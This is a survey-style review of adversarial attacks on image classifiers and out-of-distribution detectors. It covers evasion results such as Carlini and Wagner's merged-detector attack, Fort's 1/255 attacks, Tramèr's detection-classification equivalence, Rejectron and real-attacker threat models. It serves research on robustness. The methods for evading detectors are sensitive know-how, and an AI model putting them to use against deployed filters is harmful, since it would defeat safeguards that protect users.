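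The corresponding result on CIFAR-10 is much weaker evidence. The attack's success rate rose from 15.1% for in-distribution images to 29.1% for noise, but the network classified only 66% of unmodified images correctly. Sehwag and colleagues had also trained it to resist perturbations of up to 2/255 but attacked it at 8/255, so its guarantee did not cover the attack even for CIFAR-10 images. They trained for the smaller size because training for 8/255 gave an accuracy of 27%.

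### Whether the comparison is like for like

The fourfold gap is between two tasks that differ in more than the source of the image. To make the network label a dog as a truck, the attacker has to move the image out of a region that the network was trained to label "dog". A noise image has no such region around it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.93 on its own test images, about 0.75 on photographs from other sources and 0.52 on noise. Among the OOD sources, attacks succeeded less often when the starting confidence was higher. Digits, at 0.81, were the hardest to attack, and noise was the easiest.

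A fairer test would compare images that had the same confidence before the attack, such as VOC12 photographs and blurred or unusual CIFAR-10 images that all score 0.75. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be low starting confidence rather than the lack of a correct label. Sehwag and colleagues did not run this test.

The same budget also lets an attacker change some images more than others. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can move a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, but can only raise a black pixel at 0 to 0.3, half the range. Digit images are mostly black background, while photographs and noise contain many intermediate values. This may partly explain why digits were a poor starting point for attacks on both the MNIST and the CIFAR-10 networks. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the structure of the digit images is responsible, but do not say which feature.

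Stoica and colleagues offer evidence that OOD images differ from in-distribution images in how easily their confidence scores change, as well as in the scores they start with. When they added random noise to many copies of each image, the score tended to vary more between copies of OOD images. The difference was modest. This variation alone separated OOD images from CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 70% over six OOD datasets, and only 61% for textures. Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack, which searches for the most damaging direction.

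Training can reverse the usual pattern. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) reports PGD attacks on models trained to work on one dataset and fail on another. The attacks easily changed the labels of in-distribution images but mostly failed to change those of OOD images. Because the OOD data was used in training, the result is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers. It does show that an image isn't easy to attack just because it is OOD.

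None of this matters much for the modest claim. If the easiest way to attack a system is with noise or an unfamiliar photograph, the developer needs to know how the system handles it. The unequal comparison is more of a problem for the bolder claim. A high success rate from low-confidence images could mean that adversarial training gave those images no protection, or that it gave them some protection but they needed more.

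### Detectors under attack

The case is simpler for OOD detectors, because a detector that accepts a logo has failed regardless of how the system handles attacked stop signs. Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors, both set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN, which softens the softmax and adjusts each input, caught more than 78% of unmodified images from every OOD source. After an attack with a budget of 8/255, it missed 69% to 82% of the digits and photographs. At 16/255, it missed 97.4% of the ImageNet pictures and 99.8% of the digits. Attacks that started from digits had rarely worked against the adversarially trained classifier, but they worked as well as those that started from photographs against ODIN, which ran on an ordinary network.

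Attacked noise images gave the opposite result. When ODIN ran on a DenseNet, it missed none of them at 8/255 and 4.2% at 16/255. On a Wide ResNet, another common architecture, it missed nearly all of them. A developer who had tested ODIN only on the DenseNet and only with noise would have concluded that it was safe.

The other detector was a classifier trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes when shown synthetic OOD images. It missed at most 47.5% of the attacked images from any source, which is still a large increase from the 16.5% of unmodified ImageNet pictures it missed. The 47.5% probably understates how often attacks can succeed. Sehwag and colleagues found that even an attack with no limit on the change did not come close to 100%, although such an attacker could replace the picture with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time. The attack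 must therefore have failed to find changes that would have fooled the detector. They suspect that the network's gradients gave PGD too little information.

These attacks aimed only for high confidence in the target class. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, then built an end-to-end attack. It minimises

λ × D(x) + L(x, t),

where D is the distance or uncertainty that the detector compares with its threshold, L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, and λ sets the balance between them. An attack counts as a success only if the image passes the detector and also lands in the target class. Against six detectors on an undefended classifier, with a budget of 8/255, attacks from photographs succeeded between 82.5% and 100% of the time. Noise was again less reliable. Two of the detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and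 one on an autoencoder, stopped every attack that started from it.

*Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning* (Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the paper, gives detectors more prominence than the preprint did. It describes OOD inputs as something a detector should discard, and reports that small changes to these inputs let them through. The abstract still calls OOD attacks a strong threat to adversarial training, but omits the fourfold figure from the preprint's abstract. The new emphasis is better supported, because the detector results do not depend on comparing unlike starting images.

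Detectors improved a great deal over the next few years, and Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, asked whether the better ones were also harder to attack. The task was to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, a near OOD problem on which people reach an AUROC of about 96%. Fort used a Vision Transformer, a large network that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images. With the Mahalanobis score it reached 98%. Fort then changed 128 CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 per pixel, an eighth of the smaller budget in the 2019 tests:

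| Score | AUROC before the attack | AUROC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, comparing images with class names | 94.7% | Below 10% |

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the image's distance from the training data as a whole, so that features common to all the classes count for less. Averaging this score over two networks raised the AUROC after the attack further, to 78.6%. On a far OOD task, detecting house numbers, the relative score lost most of its advantage over the plain Mahalanobis score and fell to 43.2%. The plain score dropped from 99.4% to 34.5%, lower than on the near task. OOD images that are easy to detect before an attack can therefore be hard to detect afterwards, although Fort calls this weak evidence.

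The size of these drops depends on which version of the image the attacker can change. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the network enlarges them to 384 by 384, or 144 times as many pixels. Fort's main attack altered the enlarged image. When Fort limited the attack to the original pixels, the Mahalanobis score fell only to 93.1% and the relative score to 90.1%. An attacker who can only submit a small image for the system to enlarge is much weaker than the main results suggest.

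Fort did not attack the class labels on the same network, so the study can't show whether OOD attacks are easier than misclassification attacks. It adds to the separate-threat view by showing that a detector can perform as well as people on unmodified images and still fail under a change of 1/255. In 2026, Stoica and colleagues still described the best detectors as highly susceptible to attack.

### How much robustness carries over

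Song and colleagues provided some of the first evidence against the bolder claim when they found that adversarial training on in-distribution images made OOD attacks harder. They replaced the ordinary classifier behind their six detectors with one adversarially trained only on CIFAR-10 images. The success rate of end-to-end attacks starting from photographs fell from 82.5–100% to 20–53%. Attacks starting from noise had reached a success rate of 87.9% against a classifier with no detector, but succeeded at most 43% of the time with a detector in place.

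Adversarial training had also made the detectors worse at rejecting unmodified inputs. ODIN missed 24.7% of unmodified ImageNet pictures with the original classifier and 72.8% with the adversarially trained one. An attacker who needs a particular label would find the adversarially trained system harder to fool, but an attacker who only needs a picture to be accepted could usually submit it unchanged. Song and colleagues trace the problem to the network's features. In the ordinary network, CIFAR-10 images formed clusters clearly separate from other datasets, but after adversarial training the groups overlapped.

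The same drawback appears on larger networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, all trained on ImageNet by different methods. The adversarially trained versions tended to be less accurate and, averaged over 21 detectors, worse at detecting unmodified OOD images. The study tested no attacks, so it doesn't show how much protection adversarial training gave against them.

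*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) is the closest recent repeat of the 2019 comparison. It begins with an artificial two-dimensional example in which two squares contain the points of two classes and two other squares contain OOD points. A small network can, in principle, classify and reject everything correctly, even after an attack. After adversarial training on the two classes alone, every point an attacker could reach from a class square kept its correct label, but some points within reach of the OOD squares passed the detector. Training on attacked OOD points alone produced the reverse failure. The network resisted both attacks only after training on both.

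This proves that robustness can fail to carry over, but not that it usually does. The same paper's tests on images give a different picture. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, attacks of 8/255 and six OOD datasets. The averages over the six datasets are:

| Training method | What it trains on | No attack | OOD attack | False-rejection attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 and OOD images, none attacked | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
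| TRADES | Attacked CIFAR-10 images only | 72.0% | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 images and attacked OOD images | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises any change in the class probabilities when an attacker alters the image. It uses no OOD images in training, yet an OOD attack lowered its AUROC by only about 12 points, slightly less than a false-rejection attack did. On four of the six datasets it resisted OOD attacks better than ATOM, which is trained specifically to resist them. This may be because photographs share edges, colours and textures whatever they show, while the squares in the artificial example have nothing comparable in common. A network whose output changes little when a picture of a dog is altered slightly may therefore behave the same way with a picture of a mushroom.

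The table also supports treating the attacks as separate. ATOM resists OOD attacks fairly well but has almost no resistance to false-rejection attacks, so a defence against one does not necessarily help against the other. TRADES has an AUROC of only 72% without any attack, far below the 97% of the other two methods, and its 60.5% under attack is not much better than guessing. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) warns that adversarially trained classifiers resist attacks within their training distribution but may still fail when used as OOD detectors.

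Protection against one type of change can also fail against another. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested three detectors trained to resist small pixel changes. All three were still clearly vulnerable when the attacker shifted, rotated or stretched an OOD image.

### What would refute the view

The modest claim would fail if a network's accuracy under misclassification attacks reliably predicted its miss rate under OOD attacks, because developers could then skip the second test. Establishing such a relationship would require testing many networks. The 2019 results make it unlikely, since miss rates varied widely with the starting images, and the rate for one OOD source did not predict the rates for others well.

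The bolder claim would be wrong if a network trained only on attacked in-distribution images rejected attacked OOD images nearly as often as unmodified ones. A fair test would need an end-to-end attack, an attacker free to choose the OOD source after seeing the network, and a detector that misses few OOD images before the attack. TRADES comes close to a small enough drop in rejections, but it already accepts 73% of unmodified OOD images, so its rejection rate has little room to fall. One version of the claim, that robustness does not carry over at all, is already wrong for small networks trained on CIFAR-10.

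The question remains open for larger ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that every method they tested did much worse when trained on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet instead of CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 networks that Krumpl and colleagues collected would suit a larger test, since they include adversarially trained and ordinary versions of one architecture. The test could attack both the labels and the detectors on each network, using images matched by the network's confidence before the attack. This would show how much of the 2019 gap comes from the images being out-of-distribution.

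## The view that detecting and classifying attacked inputs are one problem

A developer who can't make the sign reader label an attacked stop sign correctly might settle for rejecting it, which seems easier because the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is only a factor of two in the perturbation budget, ignoring the computation required. A system that detects attacks of size ε can be used to build a classifier that resists attacks of size ε/2, and the reverse also holds. If the same is true for inputs a model should reject, the separate threat that Sehwag and colleagues described is a familiar problem with one extra label.

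### Robustness with and without a reject option

Let f be a classifier that can't reject, x an in-distribution input with correct label y, and d(x, x̂) the distance between x and an altered version x̂. The classifier is robust on x at distance ε if f(x̂) = y for every x̂ within ε of x. Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which it is robust.

A detector, in this literature, is a classifier h that can also return ⊥, meaning "reject". It is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

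- h(x) = y, so it accepts the unaltered input and labels it correctly.
- h(x̂) is either y or ⊥ for every x̂ within ε of x.

The condition on unaltered inputs rules out a detector that rejects everything. Under the condition on altered inputs, rejecting an attacked stop sign counts as a success. Stutz and colleagues also count it as a success, but Chen and colleagues do not.

Tramèr illustrates the result with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10, one of a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 and one of a detector with 90% at 8/255. At the time, the best classifier at 4/255 reached about 79% without extra training data, so most researchers would doubt the first claim at once. The second is harder to judge, since detection seems easier but the budget is twice as large. By the theorem, both claims deserve the same doubt, because anyone who had the detector could build the classifier.

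### Building the classifier

Suppose the detector h is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has changed x by up to ε/2 to produce x̂. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run h on x̂. If h returns a label, output it.
2. If h rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that h accepts, and output the label h gives it.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

The original x is within ε/2 of x̂, and h accepts x, so the search always has something to find and the random label is never needed. But the search may find some other accepted input x′. By the triangle inequality,

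d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is close enough to x that h can only return y or ⊥ for it. Since h accepted x′, it returned y. The same reasoning applies if h accepts x̂ itself. The classifier therefore outputs y for every change to x of up to ε/2, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs is also at least as high, because it returns the detector's label whenever the detector accepts an input.

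Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, one or two flipped bits always produce a string that is neither, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can also correct a single error by choosing the nearer valid string, which turns 010 back into 000. This fails with two errors, because 000 might arrive as 110, which is nearer to 111. In Tramèr's construction, the inputs that the detector accepts correspond to the valid strings.

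The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical, because for a neural network it means solving an optimization problem over thousands of pixels, and no efficient method is sure to succeed. The theorem is still useful, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Tramèr notes that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall is in generalizing to new ones. The construction adds no training data, only a slow search each time it classifies an image. It would be surprising if that search alone produced a classifier far more robust than the best known ones, though Tramèr accepts that nobody has ruled this out.

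### What a reject option is worth

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust on x at ε/2. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to produce x̂, the point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives this point the correct label, y, because it is robust on x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier must give x̂ the same label as the halfway point, which is y.

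Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, cites the theorem as showing that rejection is no easier than robust classification. This slightly overstates the result, because doubling the perturbation budget can matter a lot. Tramèr measured an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 59% robust accuracy for 10/255 and 44% for 13/255. The construction would turn it into a detector with 59% robust accuracy at 20/255, where the classifier alone would have at most 44%. The detector's drawbacks are the computation it needs and that it may accept only 59% of unaltered images, since it rejects any image on which the classifier isn't robust.

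Certified guarantees, which no better attack can overturn, closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compares a certified classifier with other researchers' certified detector. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's certified accuracy was 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector's was 37% and 32% at twice those perturbation sizes, 8/255 and 16/255.

### Ten broken detectors and an audit of fourteen

Detectors already had a poor record when Tramèr proved the theorem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type but not its parameters and has to develop the attack on a substitute. Six detectors did much worse than researchers had believed, even against the attacker who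 didn't know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten detectors was a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh class for attacked images. It caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, every attack succeeded. The average change to the image, totaled over all its pixels, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

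Another used a separate network as the detector. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function with one extra class. The ordinary classes keep their logits, and the extra class gets

(detector's output + 1) × largest ordinary logit,

where the detector's output is positive for images it judges to be attacked. If the largest logit is 8 and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If the output is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and the ordinary label stands. They ran their usual misclassification attack on the merged function, and it succeeded every time with an average change of 2.31.

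Researchers went on publishing detectors with impressive results, and Tramèr used the theorem to check how plausible 14 of them were. Each detector's published figures give a lower limit on its robust accuracy:

100% − false alarms − missed attacks − errors on unaltered images.

The limit is cautious, because an image that goes wrong in two ways counts twice. Tramèr then compared it with the robust accuracy of the best available classifier at half the budget. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier better than any that existed. These are five of the comparisons:

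| Dataset and detector's budget | Implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.9 in total | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 4.0 in total | At least 56% | 10% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 per pixel | At least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | At least 66% | 79% |

The detector with the 20/255 budget uses the Mahalanobis distance, as some OOD detectors do. The last row is one of the two exceptions.

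Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks on the classifier. Using an end-to-end attack does not fix this if the attack is weak. The detector in the 4.0 row had been tested with one, and the reported figures still implied 56% where the best classifier reached 10%. The test on handwritten digits allowed a change of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change can often replace the image with a genuine picture of another digit, which no detector should flag.

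### The same check on detectors from 2026

Any such check needs up-to-date records for classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best robust accuracy is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better results since. By the theorem, a detector with more than 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would imply a classifier that beats the record at 8/255.

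Many recent detectors use CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports catching 99.97% of successful attacks on ImageNet images at 3/255, with 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images. If the detector did as well against every possible attack, the theorem would give a version of CLIP that kept its correct label on more than 99.9% of images under any change of up to 1.5/255. The record ImageNet classifier, which had adversarial training, keeps about 79% of its correct labels at 4/255. The budgets differ, so the comparison is loose, but getting such robustness from an ordinary CLIP model with almost no extra effort would be a remarkable discovery.

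Wan and Yang's results don't support that conclusion, because they test the detector on images that were attacked only to fool CLIP's classification. An attacker who ignores the detector is the weakest kind Carlini and Wagner consider. Wan and Yang also derive a statistical guarantee for the detection rate, but it relies on a sample of attacks, so it doesn't cover an attacker who switches to a different method.

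*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares each image with ten captions, one of which is "An image with adversarial perturbations". At 8/255, the AUROC reached 99.75% for AutoAttack. On the same classifier, it was only 78% for DeepFool, whose changes tend to follow edges in the picture and look less like noise. These attacks, too, targeted only the classifier. Tramèr's formula can't be applied to these results because it needs the rates of false alarms and missed attacks at the same threshold, and AUROC gives neither.

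Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested attacks that take the detector into account. Their detector compares an image with 70 general captions and looks for an unusual pattern in the similarities. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 98.9% against PGD aimed only at the classifier, with a budget of about 10/255, and 82.4% against PGD that also aimed at the detector. The tests may differ in other ways, so the attacker's knowledge of the detector may not explain the whole drop.

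Their case also shows that a detector can pass Tramèr's check without being robust. Against the fixed attack, the detector caught 92.85% of attacked images with 5% false alarms. The formula gives 87.85% minus CLIP's error rate on unaltered images. If that error rate were 10%, the detector would imply a classifier with about 78% accuracy against perturbations of 5/255. Adversarial training achieved about the same accuracy at 4/255 in 2022, so the claim would not have looked extraordinary, and the weakness only became clear when the detector itself was attacked.

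*GeoDetect* (2026) describes a detector that measures how far an image lies from normal ones in the model's feature space, and reports that it remains effective when the attacker knows how it works. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested four scores of this kind under attacks that took each detector into account, the results were less encouraging, with an average AUROC on CIFAR-10 between 65.6% and 69.3%. They used these scores as baselines for their own method, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

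### What the theorem leaves out

All of these detectors look for altered versions of images that belong to a class. In Tramèr's definitions, every x has a correct label y, so robust accuracy depends only on how a system treats inputs within ε of labelled ones. A detector that rejects all logos far from any sign would have the same robust accuracy as one that labels them all "stop", if the two treated signs alike.

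In the earlier two-class example, "stop" leads "yield" by a margin g, which is 4 on the stop sign and 0.3 on the logo, and a change of ε moves g by up to 20ε. The classifier is robust on the stop sign at 0.1, because a change of that size can lower g only to 2. Tramèr's construction turns the classifier into a detector that accepts an input only if no change of 0.1 would flip its label, which requires g to be above 2 or below −2.

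An attacker who changes the stop sign by 0.2 can bring g down to 0, but the detector then rejects the sign, so it has the protection that the theorem guarantees. The detector also rejects the unaltered logo, but changing the logo by 0.09 raises its g to 2.1, and the detector accepts it as a stop sign. The guarantee that covers the sign up to 0.2 therefore doesn't protect the logo, even from a change less than half as large.

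### Rejection as one more class

Someone who holds the one-problem view can reply that the logos only need a label. If we label a fixed set of OOD inputs "reject" and treat "reject" as a fourth class alongside stop, yield and speed limit, an OOD attack changes "reject" to "stop" and a false-rejection attack changes "stop" to "reject". Both are then misclassification attacks on a four-class problem. Carlini and Wagner's merged function similarly gave rejection its own logit, which let the attacker use an ordinary attack.

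With one change, Tramèr's proof covers this case too. Suppose a system is robust on signs at ε, in the sense that allows rejection, and also rejects everything within ε of each logo in the set. The classifier works as before, except that it outputs "reject" when the search finds nothing. The original argument still works for signs. If an attacker changes a logo by up to ε/2, everything in the search is within ε of the original logo. The system rejects all of it, so the classifier correctly outputs "reject".

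The reverse construction only needs the detector to also reject any input labelled "reject". If an attacker moves a logo by up to ε, the halfway point is still labelled "reject", so the detector can't accept the altered logo as a sign. The two problems are therefore equivalent for a fixed set of OOD inputs, apart from the factor of two and the computation the search requires.

On this view, the attacker in the 2019 results started from a class that was missing from the networks' training data. Defences built for out-of-distribution inputs mostly add that class to the training data, using attacked examples from a chosen collection.

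The weak point of this view is that it relies on a fixed set of examples for the "reject" class. A developer can collect a representative sample of yield signs but not of everything that isn't a road sign, and an attacker will look for whatever the developer left out. This lack of data makes the "reject" class harder than the others, even though an attack on it uses the same mathematics.

### Learning to reject what nobody has listed

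Unlisted inputs are a problem even without an attacker. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable, meaning roughly that a learner with enough data will very probably come close to the best possible result. They find a necessary condition for learnability and prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings.

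This can happen when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose some blurry red octagons are stop signs and others are logos. Whether it is best to accept or reject them depends on how common each is, but a developer whose training data contains only signs can't learn how common the logos are, even by collecting more photographs of signs.

Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data required may vary from case to case, whereas uniform learnability requires a single amount to be enough for every case under study. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell how much data is enough.

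In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for test inputs that an attacker can choose freely, with no limit on perturbation size. The guarantee requires a system that can reject inputs and that sees the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. The system needs to be able to reject because the right label for an input far from the training data may not be settled by that data. It needs to see the test inputs first because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it a thousand times, and copies that might look normal individually are suspicious when clustered together.

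Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training data.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until there is no such classifier left.

The training data can't show which of the two classifiers is right where they disagree, so h's predictions there are unreliable. The method works because the correct rule is assumed to be a classifier of this type, and it agrees with the training data. If the correct rule disagreed with h on many of the accepted test inputs, the search would have continued.

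The guarantee limits the sum of two rates, the share of test inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. With n training examples and n test inputs, the sum is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is 1%. When test inputs come from the same source as the training data, the standard bound is d/n, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(d/n) is the best possible rate when an attacker can choose any test inputs, so the gap between the two bounds is unavoidable.

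The system has no fixed limit on how many of the attacker's inputs it may reject. It may reject all of them if they have nothing in common with the training data. For example, rejecting every input is correct when the attacker submits a batch of logos.

This is difficult to apply to the sign reader because the proof assumes that every input has a correct label, and a logo has none. Asking "is this a stop sign?" would solve that, since the answer for a logo is no. A variant called URejectron ignores the labels and rejects test inputs that it can distinguish from the training data. It works with any number of classes but may reject more inputs than necessary. When Goldwasser and colleagues trained on handwritten lower-case letters and added capitals at test time, the simplest version of URejectron rejected mostly capitals.

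A network with millions of weights also has such a large VC dimension that the bound is useless without far more examples. In addition, the system has to wait for a batch of test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an offensive-image filter could run once a day and flag its rejections for inspection, but a car has to respond to each sign as it appears.

Letting the learner see the test inputs also helps against attackers with a limited budget. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses Tramèr's definition of robustness with rejection and studies how much training data is enough to guarantee it. The amount in its guarantee grows exponentially with a version of the VC dimension when the learner uses rejection alone, but only linearly when it also sees the test inputs.

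## The view that a perturbation limit misdescribes real attackers

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker submit any input, but nearly every other result so far limits the attacker to changing a given image within a perturbation budget. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found this limit in more than fifty papers on defences and argued that it does not describe real attackers. They looked for a product or service that someone would have to attack with changes too small to notice, and found none. If they are right, comparing misclassification and OOD attacks at the same ε does not measure how hard either attack is in practice.

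### Attackers with more freedom than a budget allows

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that would not make a person suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
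| Any input with the required content | Spam that still carries its advert, or malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People watching pirated content will put up with cropping or a wide border, so a pirate can change most pixels by far more than 8/255. A pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many pixel values a lot.

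Papers often justify the perturbation limit with the example of an altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is easier, works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car's designers already have to plan for missing signs.

This reply works only for attacks that hide a sign. Knocking a sign over will not make a car stop where there was no sign. An attacker could put up a copy of a real stop sign, but people would notice that too. A logo that only the car classifies as a stop sign is less conspicuous, so these simpler methods are not a full substitute for an OOD attack.

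Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, an adversarially trained network that had withstood many attacks limited to ε = 0.3. They ignored that limit and changed only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's strokes. The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, without using gradients, after a median of six tries.

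In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this easier, so a developer has to weigh the lost accuracy against how often attackers turn up. In one published comparison, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

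### What attackers are known to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then examined data from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a few of the others and found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

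The unfamiliar pages were not OOD inputs in the sense used here, because "phishing" was the correct label for them. They do suggest that attackers often produce unfamiliar inputs without making small changes to a training example. But the sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a fully successful attack, which would make the detector confident that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues' own conclusion about whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

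Their argument about attackers' effort does not depend on that sample. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A query count therefore leaves out much of the effort an attack takes, namely people's time. Attackers may also get little feedback. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, the first of which block bulk attempts such as repeated queries, and it does not respond immediately.

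The poster for the same study quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature takes more effort than the optimisation. Coding agents can now do much of this engineering, so the absence of gradient attacks in data from 2022 is weaker evidence about attackers in 2026.

More recent papers add arguments but little field evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see the model or query it freely. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its account of what attackers actually do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to attack a working detector, but acknowledges that a real attacker might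 make random changes and keep whichever works best. An attacker who computes no gradients may still be optimising, only less efficiently.

### An attack with no original to resemble

In a misclassification attack, the perturbation limit ensures that the altered stop sign is still a stop sign, so that "yield" is still the wrong answer. In an OOD attack on the sign reader, the attacker only needs an image that has no correct label, and so should be rejected, but whose confidence score reaches the threshold. Nobody compares the finished image with the logo it came from. The only restriction is on what the finished image shows, because the system would be right to accept a photograph of a real stop sign.

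Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images without starting from a picture of anything. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes images and keeps the one the network scores highest for each class. The algorithm needs the network's scores but not its gradients. On a network trained on MNIST, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

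ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. The median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations when the algorithm instead used small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produce regular patterns. Some of these images had one typical feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but people would not have recognised the object without being told.

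An attacker who cannot query the target could evolve images on a substitute model, but a confidence threshold on the target would stop most of them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks gave the same label to about 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, like the "reject" class discussed earlier. On MNIST this did not help even after 15 rounds of retraining, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet a single round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network seems to have learned the style of these images, since it put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same technique into the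 extra class, so an attacker who makes images a different way might still succeed.

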